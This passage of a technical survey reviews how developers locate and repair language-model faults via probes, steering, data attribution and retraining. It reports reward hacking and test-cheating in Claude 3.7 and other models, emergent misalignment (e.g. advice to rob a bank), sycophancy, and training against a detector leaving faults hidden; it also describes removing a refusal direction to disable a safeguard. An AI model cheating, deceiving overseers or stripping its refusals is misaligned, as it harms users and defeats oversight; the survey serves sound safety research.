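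Any automatic response to such alarms acts on about 105 sound cases for every real fault. Suppose the response rewrites each flagged answer, correcting half of the faulty ones and spoiling one in ten of the sound ones. Over a million cases, it would correct about 48 answers and spoil about 1,000. The response could still be worthwhile if one uncorrected fault does far more damage than 20 spoiled answers, as a dangerous overdose might, but for most everyday errors it would make the system worse.

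A response that does no harm to sound cases is much easier to justify. For example, each alarm could start a slower second check. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. But two probes that read the same activations are unlikely to be independent and may raise false alarms on the same cases. Human reviewers, at five minutes per alarm, would spend about 840 hours to find 95 faults, and they might stop looking carefully after a hundred false alarms in a row.

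For hidden aims, nobody knows the base rate, so a developer cannot calculate what share of alarms would be true.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Once a developer has confirmed an alarm, the next task is to isolate the fault. Much of the early work on isolating parts of language models concerned factual recall. For example, a researcher might ask which layer lets a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris".

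Causal tracing, which Barez and colleagues describe as a first step in editing a model's knowledge, is used to find the layer that stores a fact. The researcher runs the model on the sentence and records the activations, then runs it again with enough noise added to the input that the model loses the answer. The researcher repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring the recorded activations of a single layer. The layer that best brings back "Paris" is taken to store the fact. An editing method such as ROME then changes that layer's weights so that the model gives a different answer.

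*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that causal tracing did not predict which layers could be edited successfully, so the layer that tracing credits most with a fact is not necessarily the best one to edit. Tracing identifies a layer that can restore the fact after damage to the input, whereas an edit has to override the fact in an undamaged model, in which other layers may hold the same information.

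Barez and colleagues report that early editing methods substantially damaged a model's general abilities and that recent methods have largely reduced this damage. A developer can therefore sometimes edit a fact successfully, but has to test the edit itself, because knowing where the fact is stored is no evidence that the edit will work.

### Sign errors in five models

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, extended this question from changing stored facts to steering a model while it makes a mistake, in this case a single wrong character. Qwen-2.5-72B was calculating the determinant of a four-by-four matrix, a procedure that alternates between adding and subtracting terms. It did all the arithmetic correctly but wrote one minus where the procedure requires a plus, and answered 323 instead of 83.

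The researchers collected such errors from five open models on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts, a calculus technique in which each step introduces a new minus sign. They replayed each model's own solution up to the wrong sign and measured, at every layer, how far the score for the sign it had written exceeded the score for the other sign. This margin was largest in the last quarter of the network in 70–100% of errors, depending on the model and task. These figures exclude errors in which the final margin was too small to locate a decision.

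The researchers then calculated a direction that distinguishes minus from plus and subtracted it from the activations at two late layers in each model. They used the same strength for all five models and counted how many wrongly written minus signs flipped to plus. In the table below, the figures for late errors cover all the determinant errors they could locate. The other figures come from cases they had set aside for the final test.

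| Model | Determinant errors decided late | Wrong minus flipped, determinants | Wrong minus flipped, integrals | Correct minus broken, determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 41% (17 of 41) | 54% (15 of 28) | 75% (70 of 93) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 24% (6 of 25) | 40% (10 of 25) | 40% (49 of 123) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% (42 of 121) | 93% (13 of 14) | 97% (74 of 76) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% (39 of 114) | 70% (39 of 56) | 59% (53 of 90) |
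| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 4% (5 of 122) | 4% (3 of 68) | 1% (2 of 137) |

Phi-4's errors were the easiest to locate, with 97% of them late on determinants and 100% on integrals, but the intervention flipped only about 4% of them on each task. The direction clearly matters in the other models, since a random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 errors across the whole experiment.

The last column shows a second problem. The intervention removes minus signs whether they are right or wrong, and in Llama it broke 74 of 76 correct ones. A developer could therefore use it only on answers that a detector had flagged, and if most of those flags were false, it would mainly damage correct answers.

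Part of the reason is that the researchers had located the layers that write signs, which are largely the same whether the sign is right or wrong. Correct signs peaked as late as wrong ones in almost every combination of model and task. In another test, copying average activations from correct solutions into faulty ones at these layers repaired almost nothing. Copying in the other direction did damage, breaking 79 of 107 correct answers in Mistral. The layers that write a wrong sign may be working normally but acting on a mistake that arose elsewhere.

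Agarwal and colleagues attribute Phi-4's resistance mainly to redundancy. About 15 late layers contribute to the sign, so a change at two of them leaves the rest in place. The resulting margin is also very large, with a median of 17.8 points on determinants. The intervention reduced Phi-4's margin by 9.0 points on average, more than in any other model on that task, but this was rarely enough to reverse the decision. When the researchers adjusted the intervention's strength to each case, about half of the errors flipped.

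One of their own results fits this explanation poorly, so the evidence that Phi-4 resists this correction is stronger than the evidence for why it does. When they replaced the outputs of Phi-4's 15 most important layers with average values, the margin fell by only 1.34 points. If those layers together write the sign, disabling them should have removed most of the margin. The averages may have preserved some of the push towards minus, because most of Phi-4's signs were minuses, or other parts of the network may have compensated.

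A second proposed explanation fits the data worse. The researchers distinguish "stamps", layers that make a minus sign more likely regardless of the right answer, from "amplifiers", layers that strengthen whichever sign the model already favors. They conclude that the intervention works better on stamps than on amplifiers. But Llama, which they describe as a pure amplifier, had the highest flip rate in the study, and Qwen, their purest stamp, had lower flip rates than every model except Phi-4.

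The main finding is more secure because the researchers chose the layers and the direction using 1,000 cases, then published six predictions for each model, each with a pass mark, before scoring another 2,253 cases. Of the 29 predictions they could score, 23 passed. One of these was that Phi-4 would resist, so the researchers did not pick that result afterwards as the most striking of ten. The 93% at the other end of the range is less certain because it rests on 14 cases. All the flips concern a single sign in a replayed solution, and the researchers could not check at scale whether the model would go on to reach the right final answer.

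Knowing where a fault is can still help in repairing it. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) used probes to select neurons associated with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and retrained only those neurons in two small Gemma models. The models' preference for sycophantic answers fell on four sets of test questions. Together with the sign errors, this suggests that knowing the location helps in choosing where to try a repair first, but gives little indication of whether the repair will work.

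### Finding the training data behind a fault

Even a complete map of the layers that write a wrong sign would not explain why the model learned to write it. Agarwal and colleagues found that Qwen already tended to write minus signs before its developers trained it to chat. They suspect that the tendency comes from mathematical text, which marks negative numbers with a sign but not positive ones, but they have not tested this. To prevent the fault in the next model, a developer needs this second kind of isolation, which traces a behaviour to the training data that caused it.

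The most direct method is to remove a training example, train the model again and see what changes. That is far too expensive to repeat for millions of examples, so researchers estimate the result. A common estimate, the influence function, is

$$I = -\,g_b^{\top} H^{-1} g_e$$

Here $g_e$ describes how the error on the training example changes as the model's weights change, and $g_b$ does the same for the behaviour under investigation. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the error on the whole training set changes around the current weights. The product estimates how much the behaviour would change if the example counted slightly more in training.

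The derivation assumes that training has settled at a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error, which is rarely true of a language model. Barez and colleagues report that the original formula performs poorly in practice, and that newer versions drop some of its unrealistic assumptions. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, add that a family of methods that needs less computation, which compares $g_b$ and $g_e$ directly, is poor at estimating the effect of removing an example. A developer needs to know that effect before deleting data. Outside auditors usually cannot use any of these methods, because companies keep their training data secret.

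Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, checked such estimates by retraining. They trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful. Removing a random fifth of the examples changed almost nothing. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The scores therefore contain information about which examples caused the harmful answers. But a drop of five points is a small repair. Every remaining example was bad advice, and training on even the low-influence ones produced a misaligned model. Scores from one model also worked less well for choosing which data to remove from another, so a developer could not simply reuse an old analysis.

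The estimates can also look more accurate than they are. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit in a model of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then strengthened it with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own responses. The cause was known from a closely matched earlier set-up, where retraining without the specially rewarded responses had weakened the habit and removing the same number of other responses had not. Standard attribution methods appeared to find this cause, with more than four times the precision of chance. But a ranking that used only the size of each training update, and ignored the habit, matched or beat the best of them in two of three training runs. The methods had identified the steps at which the model learned something, but not which responses had taught it the habit. Nautiyal tested only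 one small model, and found a more promising signal in individual words than in whole responses.

Different attribution methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A developer who uses attribution in a safety case should therefore name the method before running it, much as Agarwal and colleagues fixed their pass marks in advance.

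Attribution to single examples may fail because no small set of examples is responsible. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in the open model OLMo-3-7B by measuring how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, even though the data contained no explicit examples of the behaviour. Using an attribution method that works well for other behaviours to filter out up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs had only a weak effect.

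The researchers found the cause by changing the process that produced the data. In the half of the pairs that mattered most, a large model had written all the preferred answers and a much smaller one all the rejected answers. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. A student trained on these pairs alone had a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the student's rate was 0.6%. Across 15 further pairings of models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates predicted the student's sycophancy well.

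As with Rushby's jet engine, a rough diagnosis can be enough to choose an action. Nobody can identify which examples in this data caused the fault, but a developer can choose different models to write the answers. The diagnosis may not hold for other training data. Blank and colleagues found that the official preference training slightly reduced sycophancy in Tülu 3, another open model. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found only a modest preference for agreeable answers, which varied in strength between collections and often appeared where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that preference training is to blame at all.

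## Repairing a model while it runs

Better training data helps only models that haven't been trained yet. For a model already in use, the quickest repair is steering, which adds a direction to the activations at one or more layers without changing the weights. Steering takes effect immediately, and the developer can turn it off. An obvious direction to add is the one from the model's average activations on wrong answers to its average activations on right answers.

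### Corrected errors and broken answers

Steering can alter right answers as well as wrong ones, so a report on a repair needs two counts: the errors it corrected and the correct answers it broke. Suppose a model gets a share $e$ of cases wrong, and steering corrects a share $c$ of the errors and breaks a share $b$ of the correct answers. Accuracy then changes by

$$ec - (1-e)b$$

This is positive only if $c/b$ is larger than $(1-e)/e$, so the more accurate a model already is, the harder it is to improve by steering all its answers. A model that is wrong half the time gains whenever $c$ is larger than $b$. If it is wrong 10% of the time, $c$ must be more than nine times $b$, and if it is wrong 1% of the time, more than 99 times.

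Researchers also need to compare the result with that of a random push of the same size, because any large enough push changes some answers, including some that were wrong.

### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

In the triage experiment, Basu and colleagues tried to use their probe, which had an AUROC of 0.982, to improve the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B, the model they had probed. The model had caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), which left 79 to correct.

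Their first method used another model, Steerling-8B, which caught 51 hazards unaided. Its computation passes through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1 that a user can overwrite. For each message, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with that kind of hazard and tried five values for them. Zero worked best, although one would expect turning the hazard concepts up to help, not switching them off. On the physician-written messages, switching them off corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Switching off random concepts instead corrected 26 and lost 29. The concept layer had few active values to adjust, since 99.92% were below 0.01.

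For Qwen, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to their average level on caught hazards, and then to twice that level. Neither setting corrected any wrong answers or made any correct answers wrong.

The remaining two methods are almost identical, although the study lists them separately. Both compute a direction by subtracting the average activations on missed hazards from the average on caught ones, then add it at the last token, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. At strength 1, the layer-23 version corrected 5 hazards and broke 5, while a random direction corrected 7 and broke 7. The best results for each method show that greater strength helped.

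| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 broken |
| Autoencoder features raised (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 broken |
| Direction added at layer 22, strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | – |
| Direction added at layer 23, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | – |

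The last of these raised the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80, or 56%. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, a random direction corrected 3 hazards and broke 9, while the layer-23 direction corrected 10 more than it broke, so the choice of direction probably matters.

### How far to trust the triage result

These counts cover only hazardous messages, for which the right answer is always a warning. A change that made the model warn every patient would therefore get the best possible score, 79 corrections and no losses. Results on the 256 harmless messages would reveal such a change, but Basu and colleagues report them only for the unsteered model, which raised 40 false alarms. The best method lowered overall accuracy if it added more than 15 false alarms, about 7% of the harmless messages the unsteered model had handled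 correctly.

The result also depends on how the answers are scored. If indirect advice counts, about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards already had an acceptable answer. The steering results all use the stricter scoring. Basu and colleagues argue that this does not bias the comparison, because they scored steered and unsteered answers the same way. But some of the 19 corrections may be only changes of wording, from "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor". Depending on how many are, steering corrected between none and almost half of the 39 real misses.

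The autoencoder's failure is weak evidence against autoencoders in general. The researchers had no ready-made one for Qwen, so they trained their own on 62,662 tokens from the same 400 messages, which is very little data for an autoencoder with about 117 million weights. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, when only a few should be. The researchers think later layers compensated for the change, but the result would have looked the same if the change had been too weak or a software error had kept it from taking effect.

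The probe may also have partly detected a message's origin rather than its danger. The study's appendix contains no test within a single source, although one physician wrote 132 hazardous and 68 harmless messages, which would be enough for one. The appendix shows that the probe already reached 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so much of the signal may lie in the choice of words.

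This weakens the claim that the model had recognised the danger and failed to act on it. It hardly affects the steering results, because the steering direction comes from comparing caught hazards with missed ones, and the physician wrote most of the cases in both groups (62 of 65 caught and 70 of 79 missed).

### Why a good detector can be a poor control

An adult can weigh a baby by holding it on the scales and subtracting their own weight from the reading. The calculation requires the adult's weight, but the baby's weight stays the same if the adult loses a kilogram.

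A probe can work in the same way. Suppose one activation contains a signal for truth plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. True and false statements differ only in the first activation, so the direction from false to true is $(1, 0)$. Steering along the probe's direction also lowers the second activation, which is unrelated to truth and which later layers may use for something else.

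If the activations in both classes follow bell curves of the same shape, the best linear probe is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the difference between the two class averages, and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary within each class. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns the probe away from noisy directions, which improves detection but also turns it away from the direction of $\mu_1 - \mu_0$.

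Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this drawback in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions running from a probe of this kind to the plain difference between averages, and tested each for both detection and steering. For a fair comparison, they chose steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

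The best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. But in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the directions that steered best lay closer to the plain difference than to the best detector. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21–64% of the plain difference's steering effect, while for sentiment it steered about as well.

Even a well-chosen direction may produce caution instead of correct answers. Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions. The rate of "I don't know" answers rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors that the models did not consistently repeat when asked again, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors they kept repeating. When the model had answered the same question correctly on another try, steering towards "unknown" corrected 3–11% of the errors, and steering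 in a random direction corrected 6–9%.

### The angle between detection and control

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tried to express the difference between detection and control as an angle. They worked mainly with a small model, Gemma 2 2B, and compared two of its behaviours.

One was the model's habit of always wrapping its answer in a code block when asked for JSON, a common format for structured data. The researchers subtracted the output weights for the code-block marker from those for an opening brace, which gave a direction that distinguished the two formats. Adding this direction at six late layers removed the code block from every answer without damaging the content. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

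The other behaviour was making up facts. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, which does not exist, the model usually invented an answer. A probe separated fake names from real ones with an AUROC of 1. But when the researchers steered the model with the difference between its average activations for fake and real names, it refused less often and made up more answers. They attribute this partly to the model's tendency to copy the unusual name into its answer, which outweighs the detection signal in the last layers.

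They also built a detection direction and a refusal direction from the output weights of typical opening words, such as "Unfortunately" and "cannot". The angle between them was about 83 degrees, so pushing the activations one unit along the detection direction moves them only 0.12 units towards refusal. In four models, the angle was between 78 and 83 degrees.

Galeone and colleagues found that such an angle does not predict whether a developer can repair a fault. When the two directions are built separately, the angle for the formatting habit is also close to 90 degrees, even though that habit is easy to control. The angle is zero only if the same direction fills both roles.

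There is also no single detection direction from which to measure the angle. Two of their detectors for invented names both worked almost perfectly, but their directions were about 83 degrees apart. An invented name may change many activations at once, and any of those changes could be enough to detect it. Whether steering along one of them alters the answer depends on how later layers process it, which the angle does not measure. Llama 3.2 1B had an angle of 78 degrees and refused invented names without any steering.

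The 83 degrees may also come largely from the word lists. Both directions add the weights for "I" and subtract those for "The", while one adds the weights for "It" and the other subtracts them. If the weights for different words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would produce an angle of about 84 degrees. That could explain why the angle varied so little between models and was the same before and after instruction training.

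Galeone and colleagues partly repaired the model by turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal. On new questions, refusals of those about invented things rose from 16 to 40 out of 60, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. It is less clear that the rotation caused the improvement. In an earlier test on 20 invented names, the unrotated direction had already raised refusals from 12 to 17, and the rotated one raised them to 18. The larger test did not include the unrotated direction.

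### Errors that need different corrections

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) looked for a way to repair errors that a model can often avoid. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times. If it answered a question correctly at least six times, Liu labelled its long wrong answers to that question "overthinking".

Liu then tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably raised accuracy. The main version changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering along the general direction from wrong answers to right ones lowered it by 12.1 points. The software was working, since the same code could steer the model towards refusing requests. In the conditions Liu examined closely, steering changed 38–56% of the answers but rarely improved them.

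Removing the overthinking direction altogether corrected 131 answers and broke 177, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. Liu argues that this happened because 88% of the direction overlaps with the one that separates right answers from wrong ones in general, and the model uses the same activations to solve the problem. A small neural network that adjusted each set of activations individually did better, correcting 140 answers and breaking 104. After so many attempts, one gain of 2.8 points could be luck, but it fits the idea that the right correction varies from case to case.

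Detection was weak in this study. The probe classified 71.6% of the wrong answers correctly, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "not overthinking". It also worked mainly on finished answers. Before the model began to write, the probe was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A signal that appears so late leaves little time for a repair. Liu cites Zur and colleagues (2025), who found that steering fails once a model has committed to a line of reasoning, even if its activations still reflect uncertainty.

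Work on computer code shows more clearly why steering a model along one direction may not be enough to repair it. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied six diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly revising a partly hidden draft. Probes distinguished programs that passed their tests from those that failed, with AUROCs of roughly 0.68 to 0.82. In one of the models, 43.3% of programs passed without steering. Steering towards "passing" lowered this to 38.8%, and steering towards "failing" to 29.8%. Steering in random directions gave 42.9%.

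Miglani and colleagues suggest that knowing only that a program is wrong is not enough to repair it. One program may need "<=" in place of "<", another may lack a line, and a third may use the wrong algorithm. A single average direction cannot make all three changes and can easily disturb a program that already works.

Two other studies had similar results. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used a probe's direction to try to change the type of reasoning error a model made. Over 11,556 generated answers, the probe's direction did no better than random directions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of deriving a direction from signals of correctness, three of them trained for the purpose. In its evaluations, which were all small, the outputs changed but did not improve as intended.

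### Models that recover from steering

A model may also undo a change while the steering is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical matters while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions while it explained probability. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation.

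Such recoveries occurred in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers from this model and in fewer than 1% of those from the four smaller models. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. The counts include only explicit restarts, so they miss cases where a model gradually returns to the topic without saying so.

The model seems to restart mostly in response to its own text. When the researchers gave the off-topic opening to an unsteered copy, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did. Instructing the model to get back on track whenever it went off topic raised the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%.

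This resistance might protect a model from someone tampering with its activations, or it might cancel a correction that its developer wants. McKenzie and colleagues steered only towards irrelevant topics, so it is unknown whether models resist steering towards honesty or caution. At 3.8%, such resistance would explain few of the failures above.

A developer also has to retest a repair on each new model. Galeone and colleagues needed a steering strength of 15 for Gemma 2 2B, 5 for a Qwen model and 1 for a Llama model, and the larger Gemma 2 9B resisted the same intervention. The effectiveness of steering can also change within a training run. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that probe-guided steering became more effective at later stages.

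### Repairs that worked

Refusal is the best-known behaviour that a single direction controls. As Galeone and colleagues recount, Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of request, and removing it from the activations stopped the model from refusing. This is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal, but removing it disables a safeguard. Liu's test with refusal shows that steering can also be protective.

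*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports a more practical success, in hiring. The researchers asked language models whether to interview job applicants whose applications differed only in signs of race or gender. In simple tests, instructions not to discriminate removed almost all the bias. The same instructions failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White applicants and women over men. The models' explanations for their biased decisions never mentioned race or gender.

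The repair starts from the average difference in activations between the two groups, which the researchers rescale so that highly variable activations do not dominate. Adding a fixed amount of this direction would shift everyone equally, so they instead set every applicant to the same point along it:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h - m)\,u$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the activations before and after the change, $u$ is the direction, with length 1, $u \cdot h$ is the applicant's position along it, and $m$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4. Applicants at 5.5 and 2.2 both move to 4, so later layers can no longer distinguish them along this direction. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer and token.

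In four open models, the bias fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. The researchers had found the directions with artificial scenarios, but the repair also worked on real résumés where the only clue to race was the applicant's college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College.

The repair lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, it changed the share of applicants accepted by at most 1.8 points. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, so the study could not measure how many correct decisions the repair reversed. Good and bad changes could cancel out and leave the acceptance rate unchanged.

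This repair was easier than those in the triage and coding studies. A fair decision must not depend on race, so removing that information helps without anyone having to identify the best applicant. But to correct a missed overdose, the model needs to make a judgement about the specific drug and patient. Refusal and the code block are also simple, because the same intervention is right in every case where the developer wants the change.

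It also helps if the direction is largely unrelated to the model's other work. On Liu's measure of how separate a direction is from the general difference between right and wrong answers, refusal scores 0.999 out of 1 and overthinking scores at most 0.21. Because this compares only two behaviours, it is a reason to run such a check before steering, but the check can't yet predict the result of steering.

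The extent of the intervention may also matter. Karvonen and Marks changed every layer and token, whereas Basu and colleagues added their directions at one layer and one token. But Liu steered up to five layers at once without success. Removing race doesn't always work so well either. Karvonen and Marks cite Nguyen and Tan (2025), who tried it in two smaller models and found that it roughly halved the bias but transferred poorly to differently worded prompts.

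### Steering compared with prompting

Anyone who proposes steering as a repair also has to show that it works better than a plain-language instruction, which needs no access to the activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with such instructions on two Gemma 2 models. In each setting, the researchers used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tested how well each method detected a concept in a text and how well it made a model include the concept in its answers.

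Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: its use of the concept, its relevance to the request and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer about the bridge scores zero if it doesn't address the request.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a small trained addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
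| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference between averages detected concepts equally well, but the probe scored less than half as high on steering, in line with what Sadeghi and Becker later found. Prompting beat every form of steering on average, and its lead was larger on the larger model. With every steering method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the request.

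Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, showed that sparse autoencoders can come close to LoRA on the same benchmark if researchers use labelled examples to select and name the features, though LoRA had scored well below prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) imitates prompting by varying the steering strength from token to token. This method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and on giving a model a persona, but prompting remains better for complex instructions. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) still calls prompting a strong baseline that often achieves a better balance between control and text quality.

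These benchmarks mostly test requests that a user can easily put into words, which favours prompting. A model can already mention a bridge when told to, but telling it to avoid mistakes does not show it where the mistake is. Liu tried ten prompts against overthinking and none reliably helped. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered accuracy by 5.9 points. Taking the most common of ten answers, which requires more computation, raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 72.7%, without changing the activations. In the hiring study, steering succeeded on the same cases in which four instructions had failed. A developer would need to make this kind of comparison before relying on steering as a repair.

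## Repairing a model by training it again

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so the fault returns as soon as the developer turns the steering off. Retraining does change the weights, and a developer can do it in three ways that require very different amounts of information about the fault.

One way to repair a model by further training is to correct the training data or the rewards, which requires knowing at least roughly what caused the fault. Another is to return to a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) from before the fault appeared and continue training from there. The developer then has to know when the fault arose and change something about the training, because repeating it would probably produce the same fault. Finally, the developer can train against the detector by penalising the model whenever the detector flags it. This is easy to set up because the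 developer doesn't have to isolate the fault, but it carries the greatest risk of a false repair, in which the detector stops flagging the model while the fault remains.

### Correcting the cause

The most striking success concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o, trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance, that suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Researchers produced a similar change with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained that model on 120 examples of secure code, a fiftieth as many. Its share of misaligned answers fell to 0%, or to 0.1% according to the full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which attributes the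 remainder to one ambiguous answer.

Such a quick reversal suggests that the model's ordinary behaviour had survived the training on bad examples. That training had strengthened a sparse-autoencoder feature that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that other features had weakened and that reactivating some of them could re-align the model. But the misaligned persona can presumably survive training on good examples in the same way, and later training might revive it.

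The researchers also tried to repair the insecure-code model by training it on correct health advice. After 35 training steps, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned, so the misalignment test showed almost no difference between the two repairs. But at the end of training, this model was still more likely to write insecure code than the model repaired with secure code. The health advice seems to have stopped the misalignment from spreading to other topics without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their normal rates after 180 steps.

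This fault was also easy to repair. The researchers had created it themselves, so they knew its cause, and a fixed list of questions reliably triggered it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* warns that light retraining may not work on other kinds of misalignment.

Tracing the fault further back is harder. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origins of persona features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Training on those documents did not reliably misalign a model, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. So a developer who deleted the stories would have little evidence that the fault would not return.

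In reinforcement learning, there may be no faulty examples to delete, because the model generates its own answers and the rewards reinforce some habits over others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer could use those measurements to change the responsible reward instead of guessing.

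Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a partial success in a commercial model. Partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed signs of reward hacking on coding tasks, which means exploiting flaws in a task to earn reward without doing the work. Adjusting the usual fine-tuning reduced this. The released model still took related shortcuts, which could make it frustrating to program with, but Anthropic judged it worth releasing. More recently, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A fall in observed cheating could reflect less cheating, cheating that is harder to detect, or both.

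Developers can also intervene during the training that would otherwise cause the fault. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, steered small models towards an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, while training them on data that encouraged it. Because the steering already supplied the trait, training changed the weights less to produce it, and the trait was much weaker once the researchers switched the steering off. In inoculation prompting, Anthropic uses an instruction for a similar purpose. Researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on software tests, with prompts that asked for the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. Both methods require the developer to know which trait to expect.

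### How far to rewind

To find out when a fault appeared, a developer can run the detector on saved checkpoints. If the fault persists once it appears, the developer can use binary search, which halves the remaining range with each test, so ten tests are enough to search about 1,000 checkpoints. But the cause may come earlier in training than the first visible symptom.

*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces much of the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. To repair a fault from that stage, the developer would need to repeat only the last part of training, which takes relatively little compute. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the text about AI that a model reads during pretraining still affects its behaviour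 after fine-tuning.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which models trained on documents about how they should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if those documents differed. If a fault comes from this added stage, it will remain when a developer redoes only the fine-tuning.

But the developer may not have to start from the beginning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, changes to the final 10% of pretraining produced most of the benefit. Starting again costs far more and can still leave much of the problem. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained new models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful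 capabilities, measured relative to random guessing, fell by 33%, while the models kept their useful abilities.

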